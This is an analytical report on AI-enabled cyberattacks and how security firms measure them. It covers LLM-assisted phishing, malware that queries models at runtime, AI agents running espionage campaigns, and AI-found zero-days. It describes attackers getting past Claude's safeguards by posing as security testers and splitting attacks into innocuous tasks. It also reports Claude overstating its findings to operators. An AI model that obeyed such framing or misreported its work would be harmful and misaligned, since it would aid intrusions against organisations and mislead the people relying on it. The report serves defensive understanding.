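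Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address, as an outside attacker might, and found public information linked to 52 percent of the university's staff. They could not target the rest individually. Lures based on more information drew fewer clicks, with a click rate of 12.7 percent among people with the shortest profiles and 6.3 percent among those with the longest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the telling details, though people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

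Posting without a name may not offer much protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from online profiles, then gave descriptions of the people to AI agents that could search the web. The agents could identify people without human help. To be able to check the answers, the researchers used people who had posted openly. Someone trying to hide may be harder to find.

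Investigators seldom see this stage of an attack because the attacker reads public pages and consults a model elsewhere, which leaves no trace on the victim's network. The victim has only the finished message, and investigators may infer from its detail and fluency that a model helped. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's investigators report that state-backed and criminal groups use language models to move from mass emails toward personal messages that build rapport. They also say AI speeds up reconnaissance, but the article gives no figure.

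### Scanning of systems

To scout an organization's machines, an attacker finds its internet addresses, checks which machines respond, identifies the software they run, and compares it with lists of known flaws. Programs did most of this automatically long before language models existed, so AI saves less labor here than in research on people. It helps mainly with the work between scans, such as setting up the tools, interpreting thousands of lines of output, and deciding which machine to try first.

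A scan is also easier to notice than a web search, because it touches the target's own systems. Firewalls can block it, and a burst of probes can alert the defenders. The results may be wrong if a machine hides or misreports its software version. Even a correct match identifies only a possible vulnerability, which the attacker can't use without a working exploit.

There are few direct observations of AI in this work. OpenAI saw the users in its "Phish and Scripts" case ask for help with existing scanning tools, but those requests don't establish what they scanned. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program that used AI tools already installed on a victim's computer to search for configuration files, but only after the break-in. AI agents that run much of a campaign can presumably do their own scanning, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in November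 that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

Investigators usually have to infer AI's part in a scan, because a probe looks much the same whether a person, an ordinary script or a model chose the target. An unusually fast or well-adapted series of probes may suggest a model, but a skilled team with good scripts could produce the same pattern. The large share of break-ins that begin with exploits doesn't establish AI's role either, because exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years running, starting before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

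## How AI helps with malware, evasion and scale

Most of the hackers Anthropic catches misusing its Claude models want help with malware. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts (67 percent) worked on malware, and 65 percent tried to disguise files or code. Only 6.5 percent used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so these percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

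### Writing malware with AI

Malware that a model helped write or debug is still an ordinary program that needs no AI to run, so an attacker can keep using it even if the model's developer later closes their account.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described state-backed hackers using Google's Gemini models. The Chinese group APT41 gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to write and debug code. Google had not seen any such group achieve "breakthrough capabilities", which matches OpenAI's conclusion from its own 2025 malware cases.

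Attackers can also expose themselves by asking a company's model for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that another Iranian group had shown Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

The hackers in these cases already had some skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) also covers people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware, which Anthropic said once took years of training. One case study concerns a seller of AI-generated ransomware. These examples are better evidence than OpenAI's own cases for Baker's statement that AI lets attackers manage with less skill.

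By 2026, attackers were also using AI to find new flaws. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw was an exception the developer had written into the login rules, and testing tools designed to find crashes tend to miss this kind of mistake.

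Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit script's textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on many targets. Google said its discovery may have prevented that, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

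A Chinese-speaking group went further, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. The group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude examine the software of network devices around the clock, write exploits for suspected flaws and test them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. Flaws reported by a model can turn out to be harmless, but the group did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product. This was a clear advance on the "incremental efficiency" OpenAI had described a year earlier.

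### Malware that calls a model while it runs

A few newer malware programs get commands from a language model while running on the victim's device, whereas ordinary malware contains all its instructions. Each program sends the model a request stored in its file and carries out the reply. An analyst who examines the file finds the request but not the resulting commands, which may differ each time.

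Google described six of these programs between November 2025 and May 2026.

| Program | What it asks the model to do | What Google said about its use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the program's own code to get past antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Write code that searches, steals and encrypts files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect documents and system details | Russian military hackers used it against Ukraine |
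| QUIETVAULT | Look for more secrets, using AI tools already on the victim's computer | Used in real operations |
| HONESTCUE | Write code that fetches and starts another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Interpret a phone's screen and decide where to tap | No infected apps found in Google's app store |

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group called malware that uses AI "a new operational phase of AI abuse". But the group also found that one example, PROMPTFLUX, could not break into a device or network, and that its author had switched off the function meant to rewrite its code.

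PROMPTSTEAL is a stronger case because hackers used it against real targets. But CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks the program as LameHug, found no "meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication" over traditional malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. This is unsurprising, since the program used the model to write short commands for copying files, which a competent programmer could have included from the start.

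Malware that calls an AI model can also fail in new ways. It usually needs an internet connection and working access to the model, which the hosting company can cut off, as Google did for the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands the model returned without checking them, so a faulty command could disrupt the attack. The connection may also alert defenders if the machine has no reason to contact an AI service.

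Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles. PROMPTSTEAL used a version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through the hosting company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Billy Leonard of Google Threat Intelligence Group said his team was watching this closely. Hugging Face can block a stolen account, but it can't block a copy of the model running on an attacker's own server.

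### Code that keeps changing

Antivirus programs have traditionally blocked files that match known malware. When analysts find a malicious file, they record something distinctive about it, such as a fingerprint calculated from the whole file or a telltale sequence of instructions. Changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint, and a thorough rewrite can remove the sequence. Attackers had tools for scrambling code long before language models, but a model can make deeper changes and try something else when the first attempt fails.

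Other security products watch what a program does. Rewriting a password stealer's code does less to evade this kind of detection, because the program still has to open the browser's saved passwords and send them somewhere. But attackers can also ask a model how to imitate normal administrative work or interfere with the monitoring. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 55 percent worked on impairing a victim's defenses.

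Some attackers use AI to hide malicious code among harmless code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian hackers had used against Ukrainian organizations. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. These needless checks make the program look more like a routine administrative script. In CANFAIL, the AI model had added comments identifying unused blocks of code, which helped Google's analysts recognize the trick.

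A Russian espionage group automated the whole cycle, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

AI helps attackers recover faster when their malware is detected. Suppose a security company issues a new detection that makes an attacker's malware useless. Defenders gain a week if the attacker needs that long to rebuild it by hand, but only an hour if agents can rebuild it in that time. Anthropic wrote that attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders produce them. It did not say how long rebuilding took or how often the new versions evaded products that monitor behavior. The group Anthropic described also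 tried to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates, so it evidently did not rely only on rewriting its malware.

CrowdStrike (2026) found no malware in 82 percent of its 2025 detections, because intruders used valid passwords and software the victim had already approved. Matching files against known patterns does little against such intruders, with or without AI. Kutscher advises organizations to look instead for unusual behavior, such as an account that suddenly requests large amounts of data.

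### From one chatbot to many agents

A hacker using a chatbot has to type a question, run the suggested command and paste the result back. An AI agent can do all of this without the person, because software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step until it reaches a goal. A lead agent can also split a job among several others working at the same time. The number of targets one person can attack then depends much less on how fast they type or how many networks they can keep track of.

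Two Anthropic reports from 2025 show this change under way. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal during break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It also used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and threatened to publish the data.

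Anthropic did not say how much of the work Claude had done, how many attempts had failed, or whether anyone paid. The ransom note and attack summaries in the report are simulated examples. Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners, but readers of the report can check little for themselves.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

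Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. People still made the most important decisions, choosing the targets, approving each move from scouting to attack, and deciding what to steal.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At five minutes of review for every two hours of AI work, one person could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. That is an upper estimate, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

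Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15 percent. The hackers relied mostly on open-source security tools and wrote little malware of their own. The campaign stood out for its organization. Guru and colleagues later found that the group used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of accounts they rated medium risk.

Outsiders cannot confirm the intrusions from Anthropic's report, let alone the share of the work that Claude did, and this is the report's greatest weakness. Anthropic names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other security teams could search for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends in the same report that defenders use AI.

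Google saw agents in real attacks later than Anthropic did. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that criminals and state hackers were interested in agents, but that it had not yet seen evidence of agents in use. By May, it was describing a suspected Chinese group that had deployed two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The companies' earlier reports probably differed because Anthropic mainly sees misuse of Claude, while Google mainly sees misuse of Gemini.

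### The strongest cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers campaigns it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the most extensive.

| Attackers | Targets and results | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; email stolen from at least eight | Scouting, phishing, rebuilding malware, organizing stolen data | Choosing targets and adjusting the agents' instructions |
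| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | In one theft, login tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours | Nearly all the work in that theft | Setting general goals |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organizations targeted; several breached | Research into flaws, scouting by teams of agents | Developing the system and directing some break-ins |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organizations targeted; internal access to at least 14 | Scouting, code review, help with exploits | Choosing European political targets |

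The hacktivist's case is the clearest evidence of what AI can do for one person. The hacktivist broke into a third of the targets and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including political donor records. This success rate is about twice that of the 2025 espionage campaign, but the two are hard to compare because political websites are usually easier to break into than the large technology companies and government agencies the spies targeted.

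The ShinyHunters cases have the best figures for speed. In one, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A defender who reviews alerts once a day would have missed the whole attack. Anthropic did not say how long the same attackers took without AI, so the three-hour figure does not show how much faster AI made them.

A Russian-speaking criminal used AI agents to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, mainly to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

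Outside evidence supports parts of these accounts. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published, Microsoft described the Russian group's theft through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also listed technical indicators for several cases this time. These can help a victim confirm an intrusion, but they usually can't show how much of it an AI carried out. Readers still depend on Anthropic's records of what its users did with Claude to judge that.

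Press coverage has sometimes made the results sound larger. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defense organizations, but Anthropic's count also includes organizations that appeared only in the group's planning or scouting.

Anthropic said it picked notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It also found that humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. More automation lets an attacker try more targets, but the harm from each breach depends on what the victim had to lose.

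The attackers used Anthropic's more widely available models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none used its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable. This supports OpenAI's statement in the action plan that attackers don't need the best models to do real damage, although Opus was still a capable model.

Live use also seems to be spreading beyond a few high-profile campaigns. Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of the banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study, and 56 percent in the second. Requests to list user accounts on a system became more common, while requests to develop malware and other tools became less common. The risk scale is Anthropic's own, and the researchers acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise.

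Cheaper attacks matter most to organizations that attackers used to ignore. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time, but he expects that to change as AI automates more of the work. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his employer. If a clinic could pay only $5,000, an attacker would lose money on a break-in that costs $10,000 in labor but profit from one that costs $500.

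### What CrowdStrike's 89 percent measures

The best-known figure on the scale of AI-enabled attacks comes from the foreword to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which says that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025. CrowdStrike shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in its press release headline, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

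The foreword and the headline describe different things. CrowdStrike counted attacks by groups that use AI, which may include attacks that didn't involve AI. Suppose a gang carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used a chatbot only to translate the emails for ten of them. Its attacks would have risen by 89 percent, but at most ten would be AI-enabled in the ordinary sense.

The total could also rise because more groups are counted as using AI. If ten groups that use AI carry out ten attacks each in 2024, the total is 100. If nine more groups that also carry out ten attacks a year start using AI in 2025, the total rises to 190, although no group attacks more often. CrowdStrike may have avoided this by following the same groups through both years, but it doesn't explain in its press release or blog post how it chose the groups, what it counts as AI-enabled or how many attacks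 it counted in the first year.

Even tracking a fixed list of groups would not show that AI caused the increase. CrowdStrike would also need to compare those groups with similar ones that did not use AI. AI might explain most of the increase if attacks by the comparison groups had risen by only 5 percent, but little of it if they had risen by 80 percent. Ambitious groups that are already expanding may also be the first to try new tools, so their attacks might have increased without AI.

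The figure suggests that the groups CrowdStrike associates with AI were much more active in 2025, which is useful for defenders who face them to know. In its blog post, CrowdStrike said that most groups that adopted AI had increased their attacks, and that they used it to speed up and improve existing techniques. The company also links AI to faster movement inside networks, but that claim is about breakout time and needs separate evidence.

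### What Mandiant found in the breaches of 2025

Mandiant reached a much more cautious conclusion about the same year in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Its investigators found that AI had made attackers more productive, especially in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, but they traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant therefore judged that breaches in 2025 were not "the direct result of AI".

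This is compatible with most of what Anthropic reported. If an AI agent breaks in through a server that nobody has updated, an investigator can reasonably blame the missing update, even though the agent made the break-in faster and cheaper. Anthropic said that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, exposed systems and phishing.

Mandiant's investigators also see only part of how attackers use AI, because they examine the victim's network and attackers usually consult a model elsewhere. They could identify AI directly in the QUIETVAULT case, but they would probably miss much of the help that other attackers received. Anthropic and OpenAI see attackers' requests but often not what happened to the victim.

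Mandiant's investigations cover January to December 2025, while Anthropic's September report covers campaigns it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Mandiant's conclusion is strong evidence against blaming AI for the typical breach of 2025, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the breaches of 2026.

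## How defenders' response time is measured

Security companies publish several figures every year for how long defenders have to react to an attack. The figures cover different intervals, from seconds to months, and those for 2025 did not all move in the same direction. Some of the most alarming changes also have causes largely unrelated to AI.

### Five measures on one timeline

CrowdStrike defines breakout time as the time from an intruder's first access to their move to a second system. While the intruder controls only one laptop, the security team may be able to end the attack by disconnecting it. After breakout, the team has to search the whole network. When one criminal group breaks in and another carries on the attack, hand-off time is the time from the break-in until the second group has access.

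Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a software flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack against any victim. It is negative when the attack comes first. Time to patch runs from the release of a patch to the day an organization installs it. Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before being detected.

The timeline below shows all five in an invented attack on a company's remote-access server. The ten days to patch are also invented, but the other intervals are averages or medians for 2025.

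| Date and time | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Attackers somewhere use the flaw for the first time | |
| 8 March | The server's maker discloses the flaw and releases a patch | Time-to-exploit: −7 days |
| 10 March, 09:00:00 | A criminal group breaks into the company's server | |
| 10 March, 09:00:22 | Another group's malware is in place on the server | Hand-off time: 22 seconds |
| 10 March, 09:29 | The intruders reach a second machine | Breakout time: 29 minutes |
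| 18 March | The company installs the patch | Time to patch: 10 days |
| 24 March | The company discovers the intruders | Dwell time: 14 days |

Few real attacks would match all these numbers, which come from different sets of cases. CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers only financially motivated crime, while Mandiant's dwell time also covers espionage. The example also shows that patching doesn't remove intruders who are already inside. The company patched the flaw on 18 March, but the intruders stayed for another six days.

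### Breakout time and the response margin

CrowdStrike reported that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out, or move from the first system they compromised to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The company described the average as a 65 percent increase in speed from 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024 (29 × 1.65), so the time fell by about 40 percent.

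To stop an intruder before breakout, defenders have to detect the intrusion, triage it (work out whether the alert is real and how serious it is) and contain it, for instance by disconnecting a machine or blocking an account. The response margin is the time they have left over:

Response margin = breakout time − (time to detect + time to triage + time to contain)

Consider two hypothetical organizations. One has a security team that needs 5 minutes to detect an intrusion, 12 to triage it and 8 to contain it, for a total of 25 minutes. The other has software that automatically blocks suspicious accounts within 20 seconds.

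| Breakout time | Margin for the 25-minute team | Margin for the 20-second block |
|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes (2024 average, calculated) | 23 minutes | 47 minutes 40 seconds |
| 29 minutes (2025 average) | 4 minutes | 28 minutes 40 seconds |
| 27 seconds (fastest case of 2025) | −24 minutes 33 seconds | 7 seconds |

The team can still respond faster than the average attack of 2025, but a short delay would use up its margin. Only the automatic block can stop the fastest intruder, but because it acts without human review, it will sometimes lock out legitimate users, such as a nurse or an engineer.

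A team that responds faster than the average breakout time may still not stop most attacks. If half of all intruders broke out in 5 minutes and the other half in 53, the average would be 29 minutes, but a team that responds in 25 minutes would be too late for half of them. CrowdStrike's average would be more useful to defenders if the company also published the share of intruders who broke out within 5, 10 or 30 minutes.

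Breakout is also only a stand-in for harm. In the earlier example, a hospital had three hours before an intruder encrypted its records. A breakout after 29 minutes would make the intruder harder to remove but still leave the hospital two and a half hours to protect the records. In other attacks, the harm comes before breakout or without it. CrowdStrike saw one intruder in 2025 begin copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, in the first half of that year, a criminal group was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. An intruder who steals files from an online service through an employee's account may never need to reach a second machine.

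### The 22-second hand-off

Mandiant reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is by far the largest change in any of the measures, but it reflects a change in how criminal groups work together. A group that broke into a company used to sell the access on an underground forum, and the buyer took over later. Mandiant's investigators infer that more of these groups now work directly with a partner and install the partner's malware during the break-in. SecurityWeek adds that this step is often automated, so 22 seconds may be little more than the time one program takes to install another.

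Defenders usually have longer than that before the partner does anything. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, a criminal group infected a company's computer through a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, members of a ransomware group became active on the network, then destroyed the company's backups and locked its machines. The company could have stopped the attack by cleaning a single computer during those 70 minutes, but only by treating a routine malware alert as urgent, as Kutscher recommends.

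Hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2022, so the 22-second figure does not apply to the great majority of its cases. It matters more for ransomware, where 30 percent of cases began with an earlier break-in, often by another group. That was twice the share in 2024.

### Time-to-exploit and exposure

Patching is a race on a longer timescale. Google's researchers found that attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, as Help Net Security reports. An organization's exposure is the number of days during which attackers were using a flaw and the organization had not yet fixed it:

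Exposure = date the patch is installed − date of first exploitation

Time to patch minus time-to-exploit gives the same result. The table applies this to two invented organizations, one that patches on the day of release and one that takes ten days. A negative number means the organization had patched before the attacks began.

| Year | Mean time-to-exploit | Exposure if patched on release | Exposure if patched after 10 days |
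|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days | −63 days | −53 days |
| 2024 | −1 day | 1 day | 11 days |
| 2025 | −7 days | 7 days | 17 days |

In 2018, an organization could take ten days to test and install an update and still be well ahead of the average attack. By 2025, taking ten days to patch meant 17 days of exposure. Patching on the day of release would cut that to 7 days, during which the organization would have to rely on other defenses, such as keeping the machine off the public internet or watching it for unusual behavior.

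The mean overstates how often attackers exploit flaws before a patch is released, because a few flaws that they exploited in secret for months can pull it far below zero. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten. Kutscher wrote that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", which may be true, but the mean alone isn't enough to establish it. The calculation also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited.

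Mandiant's own cases are better evidence. The three flaws its investigators encountered most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers had used all three before a patch existed. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before the patch and three more did so afterward, so a company that patched immediately would still have kept out the later three.

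CrowdStrike published two very different versions of the same figure on the same day. According to its press release for the *2026 Global Threat Report*, attackers exploited 42 percent of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. According to its blog post, the number of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure rose by 42 percent in a year. The rise is probably correct, since SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) repeats it half a year later.

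### Exploits in the first half of 2026

When researchers disclose a flaw, they sometimes publish a proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit it. CrowdStrike found that, for flaws with a public proof of concept, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed between January and June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

In one of its examples, a researcher released exploit code for a flaw in the Linux operating system on 29 April, the day OpenAI published its action plan. The flaw lets someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. CrowdStrike detected widespread use of the code the next day, and saw activity by a group linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure. About 94 percent of the activity it detected in the first 24 hours was testing based on the public code. Some of the people running such tests are presumably defenders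 or researchers, so a surge in activity soon after publication does not necessarily mean a similar surge in break-ins.

The dates for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software, are clear enough to calculate how long a company was exposed. The patches came out on 3 December 2025, working exploit code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. A hypothetical company that installed the patch on 10 December would have been exposed for about six days. CrowdStrike's threat hunters followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in the first four days.

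CrowdStrike's 48-hour figure and Mandiant's seven days can't be read as a trend because they are measured from different events. CrowdStrike counts from the publication of exploit code, while Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, which may come days or weeks earlier. CrowdStrike's figure does mean that an organization that patches monthly will be late for almost every attack of this kind.

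### Slower discovery and better detection

Median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, by contrast, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, still about a tenth of the 146 days in 2015. Mandiant attributes the rise mostly to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The median was 122 days for both kinds of case, in which intruders try to keep reading a government's email or drawing a salary for as long as possible.

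Organizations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. They took about nine days to find it. When an outsider such as the police or a security company told them, the median time to discovery was 25 days, up from 11.

Dwell time can fall without defenders improving, because attackers sometimes reveal themselves. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who usually wanted money. A gang that locks every machine on its second day produces a dwell time of two days, and a faster gang would produce a shorter one. The longer median in 2025 is therefore compatible with criminals working faster while spies made up more of the caseload. But it does count against AI having sped up every kind of attack.

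A dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times as long as a breakout time of 29 minutes. An organization that takes days to notice an intruder has a large negative response margin whether attackers need 48 minutes or 29. The faster breakouts of 2025 hurt organizations that were already good at detection and could have stopped an intruder within 48 minutes. Slow detection was a much bigger problem for most of the others.

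### How much of the change AI caused

CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI. "AI is compressing the time between intent and execution," Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on adversaries, said in the press release. But the release includes no comparison with attackers who did not use AI, as with the 89 percent figure, so it is hard to know how much of the 19-minute fall is due to AI.

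A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the fall AI could explain. Suppose criminals used AI in one fifth of the intrusions of 2025, and that those breakouts would otherwise have taken 48 minutes on average, as in 2024. Even if AI had made them instantaneous, the overall average would have fallen by only 9.6 minutes, about half of the actual fall. On the same assumptions, AI would have had to be involved in at least 40 percent of intrusions to explain the whole fall, which seems unlikely for 2025. Even among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing Claude, only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines. AI could have helped indirectly, for example by finding better passwords to steal, but so could many other things. An intruder who already has an administrator's password can often reach a second machine simply by logging in.

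The other measures are even weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. Mandiant attributes the faster hand-offs to cooperation between criminal groups, and the median had been falling since 2023. Mean time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but 64 days of that fall occurred by 2024, the year before Anthropic detected the first espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent. In August 2026 CrowdStrike itself wrote that the rapid exploitation of new flaws "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", though it expects those models to speed up exploitation further.

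That expectation is reasonable, and the 2025 figures can't refute it. They end in December 2025, four months before Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and nine months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In 2026, models improved most at finding flaws and writing exploits for them, so an effect of AI should appear first in time-to-exploit.

Comparing 2026 with earlier years will not be simple, however. According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike's August report included automated attacks for the first time, while earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. Programs work faster than people, so including them could make attacks look faster even if attackers had changed nothing. Total intrusions rose only about 4 percent in the year to June 2026, despite the broader definition. CrowdStrike attributes this to attackers putting more time into fewer,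 more complex campaigns.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind roughly 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Both are "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, and they affect every version since PHP 5.4, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). An attacker who manages to fill that memory with the right data can run commands on the server without logging in.

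Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI, which turned the bugs into an emergency. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reported that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about the issue. AI helped to shorten the time for which a known bug could safely be ignored, but time-to-exploit would not capture this change because it is measured from disclosure or the patch.

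Calif told the PHP Foundation about the flaws, and the two spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before a public release on 21 October at 14:00 UTC. Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details had leaked before the planned disclosure. Amazon later found that someone had tried an exploit on 17 October on one of its honeypots, decoy servers that attract and record attacks, according to a statement collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Amazon could not tell how that person had learned of the flaws. It found several more exploits on 21 October, the earliest from about 02:00 UTC, twelve hours before the public release.

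Whittaker nevertheless judged that the secrecy had "largely held". Both accounts can be right, since a few people had the details early while most attackers started at about the same time as most defenders. Some website owners took their sites offline until they could update, which ends the exposure without a patch.

Attacks increased quickly after the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity shortly afterward and noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By the morning of 26 October, a research lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had seen attackers take control of his decoy servers 35 times, but he had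 set them up to be easy to attack.

As of that afternoon, SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

The number of exploitation attempts is a poor measure of the number of break-ins. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October and confirmed only two successes, both from one address. That is about one confirmed success per 100,000 attempts, although the rate depends on how many of GreyNoise's sensors were vulnerable.

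The dates in these reports also show how much the measures depend on what counts as the first exploitation. After the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the flaws as exploited on 26 October, federal agencies had until 29 October to patch them, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. The table shows time-to-exploit, counted from the patch on 21 October, and the exposure of an agency that patched on the last permitted day.

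| First exploitation | Date | Time-to-exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Amazon's decoy server | 17 October | −4 days | 12 days |
| Date of Karimi's evidence of a successful attack | 24 October | 3 days | 5 days |
| First successful attack on GreyNoise's sensors | 28 October | 7 days | 1 day |

An analyst could therefore report that the same flaws were attacked before the patch or a week after it. The first row is the cautious choice for someone deciding how fast to patch. The later dates are more informative for judging how much harm attackers could do, because Amazon did not know whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

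Some defenders were much faster than the federal deadline. The web host DreamHost had updated its entire network by 22 October, about a day after the release. But at the end of October, more than 22.6 million systems reachable from the internet were still potentially affected, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. Hosting companies can update thousands of sites at once, but PHP also runs inside devices whose owners may not know it is there and have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

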